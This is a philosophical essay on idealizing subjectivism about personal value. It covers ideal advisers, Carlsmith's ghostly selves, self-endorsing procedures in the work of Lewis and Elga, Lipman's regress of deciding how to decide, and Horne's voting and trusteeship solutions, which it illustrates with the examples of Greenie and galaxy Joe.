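The squash player should shake hands according to the example model, but walk away according to the adviser model. Tubert credits Railton and Smith with drawing this distinction. In Railton's formulation, which Rosati quotes, a person's good is roughly what he would want himself to want or pursue if he contemplated his present situation while fully and vividly informed and free from errors of reasoning. The ideal self's wants are about the actual self in his actual position. Smith applies the same idea specifically to reasons for action.

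The adviser model also explains why ignorant people have reason to learn. A fully informed self doesn't need an encyclopedia, so a person who copied her would never open one. But she could still advise her actual, less informed self to read it.

An adviser has to know which features of the actual person to treat as fixed. A craving for pickles can give someone a reason to eat pickles, but Williams's gin drinker has no reason to drink the petrol he mistakes for gin. Tubert distinguishes motivated desires, which a person forms by reasoning from other desires, from unmotivated ones. The drinker wants what is in the glass because he wants gin. His adviser can discount that desire, but has to accept the desire for gin as part of his circumstances, along with his abilities.

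According to *Good advice and rational action* (2000), Robert Johnson objected that Smith's adviser model collapses into the example model, with nothing distinctive left of the adviser. Tubert replies that the model preserves a connection between reasons and motivation, because the adviser takes the person's desires and capacities into account. She thinks the model ties reasons so closely to the actual person's psychology that it can't yield any reasons independent of that psychology. If galaxy Joe advised in this way, he would have to take Joe's love of puppies into account, which would reassure Joe. But an adviser can take a desire into account without recommending that the person satisfy it, as when the squash player's adviser takes her rage into account by advising her to leave the court.

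An adviser's feelings about the person she advises can also affect her advice. She might pity Greenie or despise her. Horne imagines the saboteur disgusted by the conservationist's comfortable life, and the saboteur might feel much the same about the present Greenie. Galaxy Joe might regard Joe as we regard an ant, and care little what happens to him.

Railton's formulation suggests the start of a reply, since the ideal self has to say what he would want for himself. Someone who expects to be in Joe's place has a stake in how Joe's life goes. But self-concern doesn't rule out pity. A person who imagines losing most of her mental powers in an accident may decide that she would rather not survive it, even though people who have had such injuries often want to go on living. If galaxy Joe sees Joe's present mind as that sort of loss, his concern for himself could lead him to give dreadful advice.

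We could require the adviser to be benevolent or, as in Horne's trustee model, bound by duty to serve the actual self's interests. This rules out contempt, but we then need to say what those interests are. A subjectivist can't answer that they are whatever the adviser wants for the actual self, because telling a benevolent adviser from a contemptuous one already requires some idea of those interests. Noggle's central concerns would help, since an adviser who had to respect what is central to Joe couldn't dismiss his life just because it was small.

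### Two kinds of deference

Joe might say that he defers all the time to people he doesn't understand. A beginner at chess can trust a grandmaster's baffling move because grandmasters win games. The grandmaster's opinion doesn't make the move good, just as a doctor's opinion doesn't make a drug work, but the grandmaster's record of being right makes up for the beginner's lack of understanding.

Galaxy Joe has no such track record on questions of value. If his attitudes make things valuable for Joe, there are no independent facts about value for him to have been right about. His confidence also isn't evidence in the way an expert's is, because he would sound equally grave whether or not he had authority over Joe. If he has that authority, it is true that creating the puppies would be a mistake, but otherwise he has only said which world he prefers.

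Galaxy Joe could still be an expert about many other things. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Galaxy Joe could tell Alfred the truth, and Alfred could believe him without giving him any authority over what to care about. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Betty, feels passionately about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend. A better-informed self could point this out, but Betty would not be deferring to an expert on whether it should count against her passion. Much of the advice we would want from an ideal self mixes facts with judgments about what to care about.

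Noggle suspects that much of the godlike observer's appeal comes from confusing truth with well-being. Truth is the same for everyone, so discarding whatever is peculiar to one person's point of view may help us find it. But what makes someone well off can differ from person to person, so a theory of well-being that discarded the person's point of view would leave out its subject.

### The ghosts

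Carlsmith sometimes consults an idealized self, and the one he trusts most is only modestly idealized. He imagines a ghost of himself with unlimited patience, who can leave his body and travel anywhere in space and time. The ghost can change one thing about the world and watch how events would have unfolded. The ghost also sees other people's lives vividly when Carlsmith has forgotten them. But he is alone, isn't much cleverer than Carlsmith, can't alter his own mind, and understands nothing that Carlsmith couldn't. If the ghost said "don't", Carlsmith would be inclined to listen.

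He then gives the ghost more freedom. It can copy itself, use any technology, and bring in people from the past and future or create new ones. It can experiment with its own mind while many copies watch for signs of trouble. The ghosts might build a parliament, a galaxy brain or a civilization. When they have done as much of this as they like, they report what they value.

The copies can't all be identical with Carlsmith, but he hesitates for a different reason. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to them. Later he is still rooting for them, but can no longer see what they are making. In the end he can't tell whether they have gone wrong, and he even begins to lose the sense that there is a right course for them to follow. He could still decide to give their values priority over his own, but he thinks this would be more like creating an answer than discovering one.

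Trust that declines with distance need not favour prejudice, because the distance that matters here lies in the steps between a person and his ideal self. A bigot can't dismiss a future self just for having stopped being one, since he may be able to follow every step of the change. He gets to know some of the people he despises, finds that his beliefs about them were false, and loses his contempt. His ideal self reaches a conclusion that he now rejects, but by a route he can understand. Joe can't follow galaxy Joe's route, and he has no record of success to rely on either, so he has little basis for trusting him. This doesn't show that galaxy Joe is wrong, but it explains why Joe may reasonably give more weight to the solitary ghost.

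Carlsmith proposes treating all such selves as candidate advisers, none with final authority. He can admire the ghosts for being brave or compassionate, and use the thought of them to strengthen what he already values, without accepting in advance whatever they conclude. He thinks he would be just as free if every procedure led to the same ideal self. A friend of his was distressed at the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, along with the parts of his character that would have produced it.

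A strict idealizing subjectivist must say that if the friend's ideal self valued domination, domination would be valuable for the friend, and the friend would be mistaken to reject it. Carlsmith instead treats what the friend would value after idealization as one more fact for the friend to respond to. He accepts that this leaves little of the original theory beyond the observations that people can be wrong about how to get what they want and can choose how much authority to give to hypothetical selves.

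Whichever of them is right, the actual self has to do the deferring. *Good advice and rational action* argues against Smith that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, and in practice take advice only from one another. When Greenie tries to defer to an ideal self, she has to work out what that self would tell her, using the limited information and conflicting values that made her want advice. She also decides which self to imagine, and when it has become too strange to follow. A subjectivist could reply that even if she does all this badly, there is still a fact about what her ideal self wants. But she can act on that fact only if she judges it to be true and takes it as a reason.

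## Choosing a standard by a standard: regress, circularity and self-endorsement

If Greenie has to do the deferring herself, perhaps she should also decide how to be idealized. Full information, coherence and closeness all failed to single out one procedure, but her own attitudes towards procedures might. Suppose she trusts calm reflection more than anger. A subjectivist could then say that her ideal self is the one who would emerge from calm reflection. The relevant attitudes could be either those she has now or those she would have once she was idealized.

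### Asking the actual self

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made an appeal of the first kind in a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what we would want if, among other things, we were more the people we wished we were. Carlsmith's character Harriet shows why this is attractive. She feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. The self she wishes she were has no such desire, so a subjectivist can count the desire as a mistake without claiming that sadism is bad whatever anyone thinks of it.

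Carlsmith raises three objections to this approach. The first is that people are torn about procedures as well as about what to value. Greenie might usually trust her cooler judgments but suspect, on the day after a forest fire, that she sees what matters only when she is angry. There may be no single self that she wishes she were. Idealizing her would not resolve the conflict, because the conflict is about how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

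A subjectivist might answer that Greenie doesn't need an explicit view about procedures. Perhaps her habits of thought already amount to a method for working out her values, and she just hasn't carried it through, as someone can know how to do long division without knowing the answer to a particular sum. Carlsmith accepts that there is something she would do in any fully described situation. But treating all of these choices as steps in one plan, and not as partly noise or error, takes substantial interpretation. In his example, Bob would set up a different kind of inner parliament to settle his values depending on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he had read certain books. If we asked him which of these situations best represented his real plan, his answer might also depend on what he had for breakfast. The rules of long division determine which steps are mistakes, but Bob's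 habits may not contain any rule that does this.

The second objection is that attitudes about procedures shouldn't automatically outrank other attitudes. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wants not to want it. Both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the desire about a desire should take priority. We readily favor it in this case because we dislike sadism. But a pianist who loves music might have a faint wish, left over from her upbringing, that she cared more about money. Few people would say that her ideal self has given up the piano.

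Franklin, Ashton and colleagues call preferences about one's own preferences "meta-preferences" in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a paper about how AI systems alter what people want. They point out that the usual requirements for idealized preferences, such as full information, rational reflection and freedom from pressure, are themselves meta-preferences. Someone else might feel that her true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of her life. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, which seems right in the pianist's case.

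The obvious remedy, weighing all these desires by their strength, is itself a procedure that Harriet might reject. It lets the pianist keep her music, and it rids Harriet of her sadism if her wish to be rid of it is the stronger desire. But Harriet might think that her wish to be kinder should win even on days when her spite is stronger. We would then have to either let her view of weighing decide the matter, which again gives priority to an attitude about procedures, or choose a procedure for her.

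Consistency raises the same difficulty. Franklin and colleagues suggest treating the desire for consistency as a preference of a still higher order. Carlsmith asks why it should be able to eliminate other values instead of counting as one value among many, though he thinks there is more to say in its favour. Part of the answer may be that inconsistency can defeat a person's own aims, as it did when Francene paid to end up where she started. That gives her a good reason to make her preferences about holidays consistent. Greenie has less reason to give up either her love of forests or her horror of violence if the conflict between them causes her only some sleepless nights.

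Carlsmith's third objection is that, on this view, the choice of procedure could never be mistaken. If Greenie's present attitudes fix the procedure, she judges everything else she cares about by those attitudes and has no standard by which to judge them. Yet people do seem to make mistakes of this kind. Someone might favour a procedure that locked in her beliefs so early that she remained deceived for good. Someone else might favour one way of balancing principles against intuitions, then learn that it would lead her to abandon a value she cherishes. She could conclude that her way of balancing them was wrong and keep the value.

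This last case suggests a reply, because the woman criticizes her procedure from the standpoint of her other attitudes. A subjectivist could let all of Greenie's actual attitudes bear on one another, and then none of them would be beyond criticism. But he would have to say how to combine them when they conflict, and Greenie may be torn about that too. He would also have no way to correct someone whose attitudes all supported the procedure that kept her deceived. We want to tell this person that she wouldn't choose that procedure if she were more idealized, which appeals to attitudes she doesn't yet have.

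### The circle

On the second approach, the right procedure for Greenie is the one she would choose if she were idealized. But she would have to be idealized by the right procedure, so the account is circular. It is like saying that the best voting procedure is whichever one would win a vote held under the best voting procedure.

This is circular but still meaningful, like an equation with the unknown on both sides, which may have one solution, several or none. Suppose that each procedure produces a self who approves of exactly one procedure, and let *f*(P) be the procedure approved of by the self that P produces. P is self-endorsing if *f*(P) = P.

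Greenie might be considering three procedures. P is a year of reading and calm discussion, Q is a year living among radical activists, and R is a year alone in the woods. The table gives two ways the resulting selves might judge the procedures.

| Procedure that produced the self | Procedure she approves of, first case | Procedure she approves of, second case |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | Q |
| Q | Q | R |
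| R | P | P |

In the first case, both P and Q endorse themselves. Greenie can rule out R, since the self who comes back from the woods thinks she should have spent the year reading. But if P produces the conservationist and Q the saboteur, Greenie still has to choose between two confident selves who each recommend the process that produced them. P has the approval of two selves out of three, but that count depends on how we drew up the list. If we had counted one year and two years with the activists as separate procedures, and both of the resulting selves approved of the longer one, P and the two-year version would have two approvals each.

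In the second case, no procedure produces a self that endorses it. The self that P produces directs Greenie to Q, the self that Q produces directs her to R, and the self that R produces directs her back to P.

With three procedures, there are 27 possible patterns of approval. Exactly one procedure endorses itself in 12 of them, two do in 6, all three do in 1, and none does in 8. The patterns are not equally likely, so these figures don't measure how often each situation would arise. But they show that requiring self-endorsement has no built-in tendency to yield a single answer.

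### Why self-endorsement is cheap

In practice, we should probably expect too many procedures to be self-endorsing. Carlsmith explains that if a procedure leaves Greenie with certain values, she will want people to act on them. Since the procedure has just led her to do so, she has a reason to approve of it. This reasoning works for almost any values and almost any procedure. For example, anyone who could brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips could probably also get him to describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

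Not every procedure would pass the test of self-endorsement. If someone used lies to make Greenie value honesty above everything, the resulting self might well condemn the way she was made. People can also be glad of an outcome without approving of how it came about. A doctor who loves medicine, but applied to medical school because he misread a form, wouldn't advise others to misread forms, because he judges careers by something other than how people came to choose them. If a subjectivist makes self-endorsement the test of a procedure, the ideal self has less room for this kind of criticism. She can object that the procedure was cruel or might easily have given her different values, but not that it led her away from what was already valuable for her.

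So a defender of self-endorsing procedures can't answer the charge of circularity just by pointing to the ideal self's approval. The saboteur's approval of Q gives Greenie very little reason to choose Q, because she could have predicted that approval without knowing whether Q was a good way to find out what to care about. An ideal self's *disapproval* of her own procedure might still matter.

### Methods that recommend themselves

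Philosophers of science have studied the same question about methods of forming beliefs. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis (1971) considers someone looking for an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. She wants the most accurate method but can't tell directly which that is, so she has to estimate the accuracy of each, and she needs an inductive method to do that. Similarly, if several consumer magazines each ranked consumer magazines, a reader would have to decide which magazine to trust before she could use its ranking to choose one.

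Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He doesn't think immodesty is enough to earn our trust, because it is "too easy to come by." He borrows from S. F. Barker the example of a fortune-teller who says that her crystal ball is reliable, and that she checked by looking into it.

Lewis argues that immodesty is still necessary for what he calls "stable trust". Suppose you want accuracy, and you trust a method that isn't immodest because it rates a rival as more accurate than itself. If you really trust the method, you should switch to the rival. If the rival isn't immodest either, you should switch again, and you can stop only when you reach a method that doesn't rate another as more accurate.

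How far this condition narrows the choice depends on the rivals and on how we measure accuracy. Lewis tests it on a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose that everything belongs to one of *k* kinds, and that we have examined *s* things, of which *s*ᵢ belong to kind *i*. The probability that the next thing belongs to kind *i* is then

(*s*ᵢ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

The number λ measures how cautiously a person learns from experience. Suppose a bag holds balls of two colours and the first one drawn is red. Someone who uses λ = 2 will give a probability of 2/3 that the next ball is red. Someone who uses a huge λ will stay close to 1/2, and someone who uses λ = 0 will be certain that the next ball is red.

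Lewis proves that, if we measure accuracy by the average squared error that Carnap used, exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample. That uniqueness seems desirable in a test of self-endorsement, but when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0. A person who followed it would be certain of the second ball's colour after seeing the first. Before seeing any balls, she would be certain that any two of them were the same colour.

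Lewis thinks this is clearly unreasonable. He keeps the requirement of immodesty and concludes that we should consider a wider class of methods or, as he prefers, measure accuracy differently. But changing the measure can make the test useless, because if estimates of accuracy disregard circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out, every method in Carnap's family is immodest, whatever the evidence. Whether the requirement selects one bad method or admits them all can therefore depend on choices we make before applying it.

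Greenie would have to make similar choices about which procedures to compare and what counts as an ideal self's approving of one. She is also worse off than Lewis's believer in one respect. The believer's methods aim at accuracy, and there is a fact about how many of the balls are red, even if she can only estimate it. On the subjectivist's view, Greenie has no such fact to estimate, so she can't reject a self-endorsing procedure as inaccurate.

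Lewis's argument that immodesty is necessary still carries over, because it depends on trust more than on accuracy. If Greenie treats the verdicts of the self produced by R as authoritative, and that self tells her to defer to the self produced by P, she has to do so. She therefore can't settle on R while trusting the self it produces.

### Undermining oneself

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, gives a second reason why a person's most basic policy must support itself. He discusses conciliatory views of disagreement, on which you should move at least a little towards a trusted adviser's opinion if you learn that she disagrees with you on the same evidence. If you hold such a view and a respected friend rejects it, then by that view's own standard, you should become less confident in it.

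Elga thinks that this makes a fully conciliatory view incoherent. In the version of the paper in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement* (2010), he explains the problem by developing Lewis's comparison with consumer magazines. Suppose the editors of one magazine tell their readers to buy only toaster X, and also to follow a rival magazine whose editors recommend buying only toaster Y. The readers can't follow all of this advice. An inductive method can have conflicting requirements in the same way. A person's method might require her to hold one belief after seeing lightning and then a rainbow, but also require her to switch, as soon as she sees the lightning, to another method that requires a different belief after the same observations.

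The editors can put their own magazine first every year without vanity, because they can't offer their advice on toasters as good advice while saying that contrary advice is better. Elga concludes that, to be consistent, any fundamental policy, rule or method must be dogmatic about its own correctness. A method is fundamental, in his sense, if no other method governs or evaluates its application. He recommends moving toward other people's views on many subjects, but not on disagreement itself. He thinks this exception isn't arbitrary, because every fundamental method needs one like it. Littlejohn (2014) denies that conciliatory views need any such exception, and thinks their defenders should concede nothing to the objection.

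If Elga is right, an ideal self who is modest about how she was made seems to have a problem. Yet many of us would sooner trust an adviser who admitted that her upbringing might have distorted her values. Elga extends his argument to people who only become less sure of their method, because a change in confidence can also change how they respond to later evidence. But Lewis's definition of immodesty allows some humility, since a method is immodest if it does at least as well as its rivals by its own estimates, even if those estimates are low for all of them. Greenie's ideal self can likewise believe that she is probably wrong about something important, as long as she doesn't think another self would be a better guide.

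A plan to rest, then read, and then decide how to go on reflecting is coherent. Each stage can lead to a different method because no stage is fundamental. The fundamental policy is the whole plan, under which Greenie starts somewhere and then follows whatever procedure her improved self approves of, until she reaches one that endorses itself. This is sensible because nobody has to design a perfect procedure in advance, and each change can be small enough for Greenie to understand.

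The table shows how far it would take her. In the second case, she would go from P to Q to R and back again without stopping. In the first case, she would stop, but where she stopped would depend on where she began. If she started with the year of reading or the year in the woods, she would end up with P. If she started with the activists, she would stay with Q. Since her actual self chooses the starting point, her present attitudes would settle the matter after all, and they might be as conflicted or as mistaken as Carlsmith's objections suggest.

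Elga's requirement is also easier to apply to a magazine than to a person. The woman who doubted her way of balancing principles against intuitions was evaluating it by the rest of what she cared about, so it wasn't fundamental in Elga's sense. Perhaps none of the procedures Greenie could write down is fundamental for her. If so, she can give up any of them without incoherence, and she can't cite Elga as a reason to be dogmatic about one of them.

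### Deciding how to decide

Even if a procedure endorses itself, Greenie may wonder whether she should have checked it more thoroughly. Carlsmith imagines someone telling him that what is valuable for him is whatever he would want if ten copies of him thought about it for a thousand years, and took no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years' thought. He asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more layers of checking. He pictures an army of ghostly copies of himself, none of whom can move until his supervisors arrive, and more supervisors can always be added.

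The procedure is supposed to determine his values, but for any procedure he describes, he can think of another that might correct its mistakes. It seems arbitrary to treat the first one as final. This is his worry here, rather than running out of time or whether he can be certain of reaching the truth.

Economists face a similar regress when they study people who find it costly to think. The seemingly natural model, in which such people weigh the cost of finding the best action against the benefit, oddly assumes that people who choose actions imperfectly because choosing well is hard still choose perfectly among ways of deciding. We could add a decision about how to decide, but that decision may be hard too. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to show that this regress doesn't make such models inconsistent.

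Lipman describes an agent who can take $100 or an unknown sum. In one version, the unknown sum is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so in a sense he has all the information he needs, but he doesn't know what it implies. He therefore has more than two options, since he can also try to work out whether the number is prime.

Some made-up figures show how the levels build up. Suppose he thinks the number is as likely as not to be prime:

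- If he doesn't calculate, he can expect $100 whichever option he takes.
- If a calculation costs $20 and is sure to work, he can expect $130, because he will get $200 half the time and fall back on the $100 otherwise.
- If there is only one chance in four that his calculator can handle so large a number, and he pays the $20 either way, his expectation falls to $92.50, and he does better not to try.
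- If he can find out whether the calculator is good enough by paying $1 for the manual, he can expect $106.50 by buying it first and calculating only if it is.

Of course, he may also be unsure whether he will understand the manual.

Lipman represents this as a sequence of sets of options. The first contains only the actions. Each later set adds every way the agent has of resolving what he is unsure about, given the options in the previous set. The regress would end at a fixed point, a set to which this operation adds nothing new. Lipman shows that a fixed point always exists, but reaching it may require a transfinite sequence, in which we collect everything from infinitely many steps and then continue from there.

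The economist needs the sequence to describe everything the agent could do and how it all looks to him, but the agent doesn't have to think through any of it. Once the description is complete, Lipman assumes that the agent takes whichever option seems best to him, however poorly he understands the options. Lipman thinks we have to assume this because we couldn't predict someone who acted purely on whim.

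Part of this helps Greenie. She can act reasonably, for instance in applying for a job, without first having approved her way of deciding, her way of approving it, and so on forever. At some point she can do what seems best, and this need not mean that she failed to carry out a more rational way of deciding.

But Lipman's agent already prefers more money to less, and every level of his regress concerns how to get it. At the fixed point, he can take the option that seems best because he has a standard for judging his options. Greenie's regress is about which standard to use. She could have a complete list of her options, including every way of reflecting on them, and still find that one seems best by the conservationist's standard and another by the saboteur's.

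Lipman's assumption is also harder for a strict idealizing subjectivist to use. He can allow that Greenie, like everyone, must sometimes act on how things seem to her. But he thinks how things seem to her now doesn't make anything valuable for her, so he still has to say which procedure does, and why that procedure doesn't need further checking.

### Which norms to consult

Even if Greenie knew the answers to all these questions, she might still face the gap that Clarke-Doane finds between knowing what one ought to do and settling what to do. In his example, we ought to kill one person to save five, but we "ought-Twin" to let the five die. Ought-Twin is a different property, picked out by another community's moral vocabulary. Someone who knew all the facts about both properties could still ask which to consult.

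Telling her that she ought to consult what she ought to do would not help, because it is equally true that she ought-Twin to consult what she ought-Twin to do. Each set of norms endorses itself, just as P and Q did.

Clarke-Doane considers the realist reply that people can know what they ought to do without being moved to do it. Clarke-Doane answers that this would explain a lack of motivation, but someone may be ready to act and still not have decided which norms to act on. A second reply is that "ought" picks out a more natural property than "ought-Twin" does, in the sense in which being made of gold is a more natural property than being made of gold or cheese. Clarke-Doane borrows an answer from Matti Eklund, in which two communities have different ideas of what is tasty and one happens to like foods that share a chemical element. That community's word "tasty" would pick out a more natural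 property, but we wouldn't conclude that its members had better taste. If the realist says that naturalness is itself normative, there will be a twin of naturalness to set against it.

The realist could also deny that twin properties exist. Clarke-Doane thinks we would still have to decide whether to guide our actions by the normative properties that remained.

The most promising reply is that knowing what one ought to do just *is* having settled what to do, so there is no gap between them to close. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes one more fact, then settling has a counterpart, and we can ask which of the two to go by. If it expresses a practical commitment, the questions do stop, but because of the commitment rather than any further knowledge.

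A realist might object that we can define a twin for any word we like, and it doesn't follow that anyone has a real doubt about which to use. If a woman knows that she ought to save her child and asks whether to do what she ought-Twin to do instead, we may suspect that she is confused or hasn't fully taken in what she knows. Clarke-Doane insists that the doubt needn't arise in either of these ways, but his example depends on a property that nobody we know cares about.

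Greenie's doubt is easier to take seriously, because the two sets of norms come from her own ideal selves rather than from an imaginary community. She is drawn both to what she ought to do by the conservationist's values and to what she ought to do by the saboteur's. A realist can say that only one of these is what she really ought to do, but a subjectivist who has found two self-endorsing procedures and no basis for choosing between them cannot.

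Clarke-Doane also doubts that we always need normative knowledge to decide. Knowing that a child is drowning and that we can save him is enough to settle whether to help, and someone who also checks whether helping would be good has had what Bernard Williams called "one thought too many". Perhaps, then, Greenie should stop comparing procedures and look at the power stations and the people who work in them. This is good advice for many decisions, but it will help her less here if she is already torn between the forests and the workers.

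According to Clarke-Doane, an intention, or something close to it, does end deliberation, because a person can't both do a thing and not do it. If Greenie intends to become a conservationist, she has settled what to do. But she would have settled it just as firmly by intending to become a saboteur, so having stopped deliberating gives her no reason to think that she decided well.

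## Letting the ideal selves vote, or letting the actual self choose among them

Horne considers two ways an idealizing subjectivist could handle disagreement among Greenie's ideal selves. In his democratic solution, each ideal self votes on what Greenie should do, a rule combines the votes, and Greenie ought to do whatever wins. The saboteur then can't win just by recommending herself. In his trusteeship solution, the actual Greenie chooses one ideal self and gives her authority. Horne prefers trusteeship, although he expects that some voting rule could give definite answers.

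### Counting the votes

Suppose that Greenie has seven ideal selves, who rank three careers as follows.

| Number of ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sabotage | Marine biology | Climate science |
| 2 | Marine biology | Climate science | Sabotage |
| 2 | Climate science | Marine biology | Sabotage |

Under plurality rule, each self votes for her favourite, and sabotage wins with three votes to two for each rival. But four of the seven selves put sabotage last, so it would lose to either rival by four votes to three in a head-to-head contest. An option that loses every such contest is called a Condorcet loser, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the risk of electing one as the most pervasive problem with plurality rule. Requiring an absolute majority would give Greenie no answer, because no career is the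 favourite of four selves.

The Borda count uses each self's whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Marine biology wins with 9 points, and the other two options get 6 each. Human voters may struggle to rank a long list of options, but Horne points out that ideal selves know their own preferences immediately.

This result fits Horne's hunch that a vote would favour moderate options because the extreme ones would tend to cancel out. The median voter theorem offers some support. It assumes that the careers lie along a single line from most to least extreme, that each self prefers careers nearer to her favourite, and that the voting rule elects any career that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote. The winner is then the favourite of the self in the middle, here marine biology. Horne doubts that careers can be lined up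 in this way, or that extremity would be the right measure if they could.

How moderate the self in the middle is also depends on which selves vote. If we add four more selves who rank the careers as the first three do, sabotage wins the Borda count by 14 points to 13 and 6, and the self in the middle is a saboteur. This can happen without any change in Greenie, because we may just have distinguished more finely among her ideal selves. Most voting rules depend only on how many voters cast each ballot. That suits an election among citizens, whom we know how to count. It is much less clear whether a saboteur who loves jazz and an otherwise identical saboteur who prefers opera should have one vote or two between them.

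Horne says that a person has one ideal self for each consistent set of values in her outlook from which idealization could start. To count the selves, then, we must first know how to count values. Three compatible values can form seven such sets, and four can form fifteen. If one of three compatible values is Greenie's love of forests, and we describe it as two values, one for rainforests and one for pine woods, the number of votes rises from seven to fifteen. We could weight each self's vote instead, perhaps by how close she is to the actual Greenie, but closeness proved just as hard to measure.

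The result depends on the voting rule as well as on which selves vote. If we add two saboteurs instead of four to the original seven selves, sabotage beats each rival by 5 votes to 4, but marine biology wins the Borda count with 11 points to sabotage's 10 and the third option's 6. Condorcet would have chosen sabotage and Borda marine biology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that their dispute, which began in the eighteenth century, is still not settled.

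Greenie also can't assume that her ideal selves will vote honestly. Full information and coherence don't make them truthful, and a self who is willing to blow up a power station may also be willing to misreport her second choice. Because the selves are fully informed, they know how the others will vote. If two of the five saboteurs in this last case falsely rank marine biology below climate science, sabotage wins the Borda count by 10 points to 9 and 8.

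In Francene's holiday case, a vote can even bring back the incoherence that idealization removed. If each of her three coherent rankings gets one vote, New York beats San Francisco, San Francisco beats Los Angeles, and Los Angeles beats New York, each by 2 to 1. These are the circular preferences she started with. The Borda count produces a tie, with three points for each city.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Someone impressed by such results might expect the ideal selves to agree on small matters but reach no verdict on larger ones, such as a career. Horne is more hopeful. We could easily design a rule that always produces a winner by breaking ties alphabetically, but Greenie would then have no more reason to care about the result than about a coin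 toss.

### Knowing and caring about the result

Horne's main objection would remain even if we found a perfect rule. Subjectivism is attractive partly because it connects a person's reasons with what she cares about, so that she can hope to discover those reasons and be moved by them. The vote weakens this connection. To know what she has reason to do this afternoon, Greenie would need to know the preferences of a great many ideal selves and the result of a complicated calculation.

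If someone told Greenie the result of the vote, she might be unmoved by it without being irrational, because her ideal selves may have supported the winning option for different, even incompatible, reasons. Those who favour climate science might rank marine biology second because they love research, while the saboteurs might rank it second because a research ship could carry them close to an oil platform. Marine biology could then win even if there were no single outlook from which Greenie could see why she should choose it.

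The complaint about knowledge doesn't give trusteeship much of an advantage, because trusteeship requires Greenie to know which ideal self she would choose if she were aware of all of them, and this may be just as hard to find out. Horne accepts that a theory of what makes something a reason need not include a way for people to discover their reasons, though he hopes it won't make them impossible to discover.

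The complaint about motivation does count against the vote in particular, but a defender might reduce its force. Nicholas Southwood (2019), in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, considers a similar problem for contractualists, whose theories appeal to what people would agree to under suitable conditions. He wants the agreement to reflect what we are actually like, and bases his proposal on Smith's adviser model. Horne suggests that this idea could help the democratic solution. The ideal selves would then vote on what to advise the actual Greenie to do, given her fears and limitations, and they might reject careers that she could never bring herself to pursue. But she could still find that no single outlook made sense of the advice.

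### Entrusting one ideal self

In the trusteeship solution, we imagine the actual Greenie, with her present values and confusions, surveying every ideal self and choosing which one to be. The self she would choose determines what she has reason to do, and she should do what that self would want her to do. Horne admits that nobody could really carry out this survey, so the theory depends on what Greenie would choose, not on any choice she has made.

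The name comes from political theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, a delegate follows the expressed preferences of the people she represents, while a trustee follows her own judgment about what is best. Edmund Burke thought representatives should be trustees, and told Bristol's voters that the man they chose was a member of Parliament, not of Bristol. Greenie's ideal self can't be her delegate, because Greenie's preferences conflict and a self who only repeated them would be no improvement on her. As a trustee, the ideal self decides on ends as well as means, but she has a duty to act on her best understanding of Greenie's interests.

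Burke thought that a member of Parliament should serve the whole nation. The saboteur might similarly think that she should serve the forests, even if Greenie ends up in prison. Horne's trustee may serve the forests only if doing so is in Greenie's interests. It is as hard for a subjectivist to say what those interests are here as it is in the case of a benevolent adviser.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin faced a similar difficulty. She wanted representatives to be free to use their judgment, and the people they represent to be able to authorize them and hold them to account. She relied on the people's objective interests to tell whether either side had lost its independence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she never adequately explained how to identify those interests. She recommended judging representatives by the reasons they give for going against people's wishes.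 Greenie could apply this test to the saboteur, whose reasons she can follow even if they horrify her. But galaxy Joe would fail it, because he can't explain his patterns of light to Joe.

If Greenie's preferences are good enough for choosing a trustee, why can't she use them to choose a career directly? Some subjectivists do count only a person's actual desires. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends idealized subjectivism against this alternative in a reply to critics. Horne answers that someone choosing an ideal self sees more than someone choosing an action. Greenie may like the sound of a job in New York, but when she looks at the climate scientist, she also sees how the job fits into a whole life and what that life is for. A very strong desire for the job could still determine her choice by ruling out every ideal self who wouldn't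 recommend it.

### Switching trustees

Suppose Greenie chooses the marine biologist in January, but by March she is doing what the saboteur would want. Both were among her ideal selves in January, so it is hard to see what mistake she has made. If she can switch whenever she likes, her choice in January did not bind her to anything.

Horne replies that the saboteur of January is no longer one of Greenie's ideal selves. By March, Greenie has paid for her training, joined a research team and committed herself to biology, and we have to idealize her as she is then. She makes a mistake if she follows the saboteur of January, who knew nothing of this commitment, but not if she follows a saboteur who takes all this into account and is still among her ideal selves.

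On this reply, switching has drawbacks but isn't ruled out, and how serious they are depends on Greenie. If she changes her mind after an hour, before she has spent any money, and doesn't care about keeping commitments, the new saboteur will be almost exactly like the old one. Horne's own definition suggests a stricter reply. Greenie should follow the ideal self she would choose, so it isn't enough that the March saboteur is one of the candidates. If she would still choose the biologist in March, she is wrong to follow the saboteur, and if she would now choose the saboteur, she is wrong to stay on the ship. She can therefore make mistakes, but someone who would choose a different ideal self every week would have different reasons every week.

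Her first trustee would also influence her later choices. After a year of following the saboteur's advice, Greenie would have new friends, new habits and perhaps a criminal record, which would affect how she saw the other candidates. A trustee who could change her preferences in this way would have little reason to fear being replaced.

### Why the actual self gets to choose

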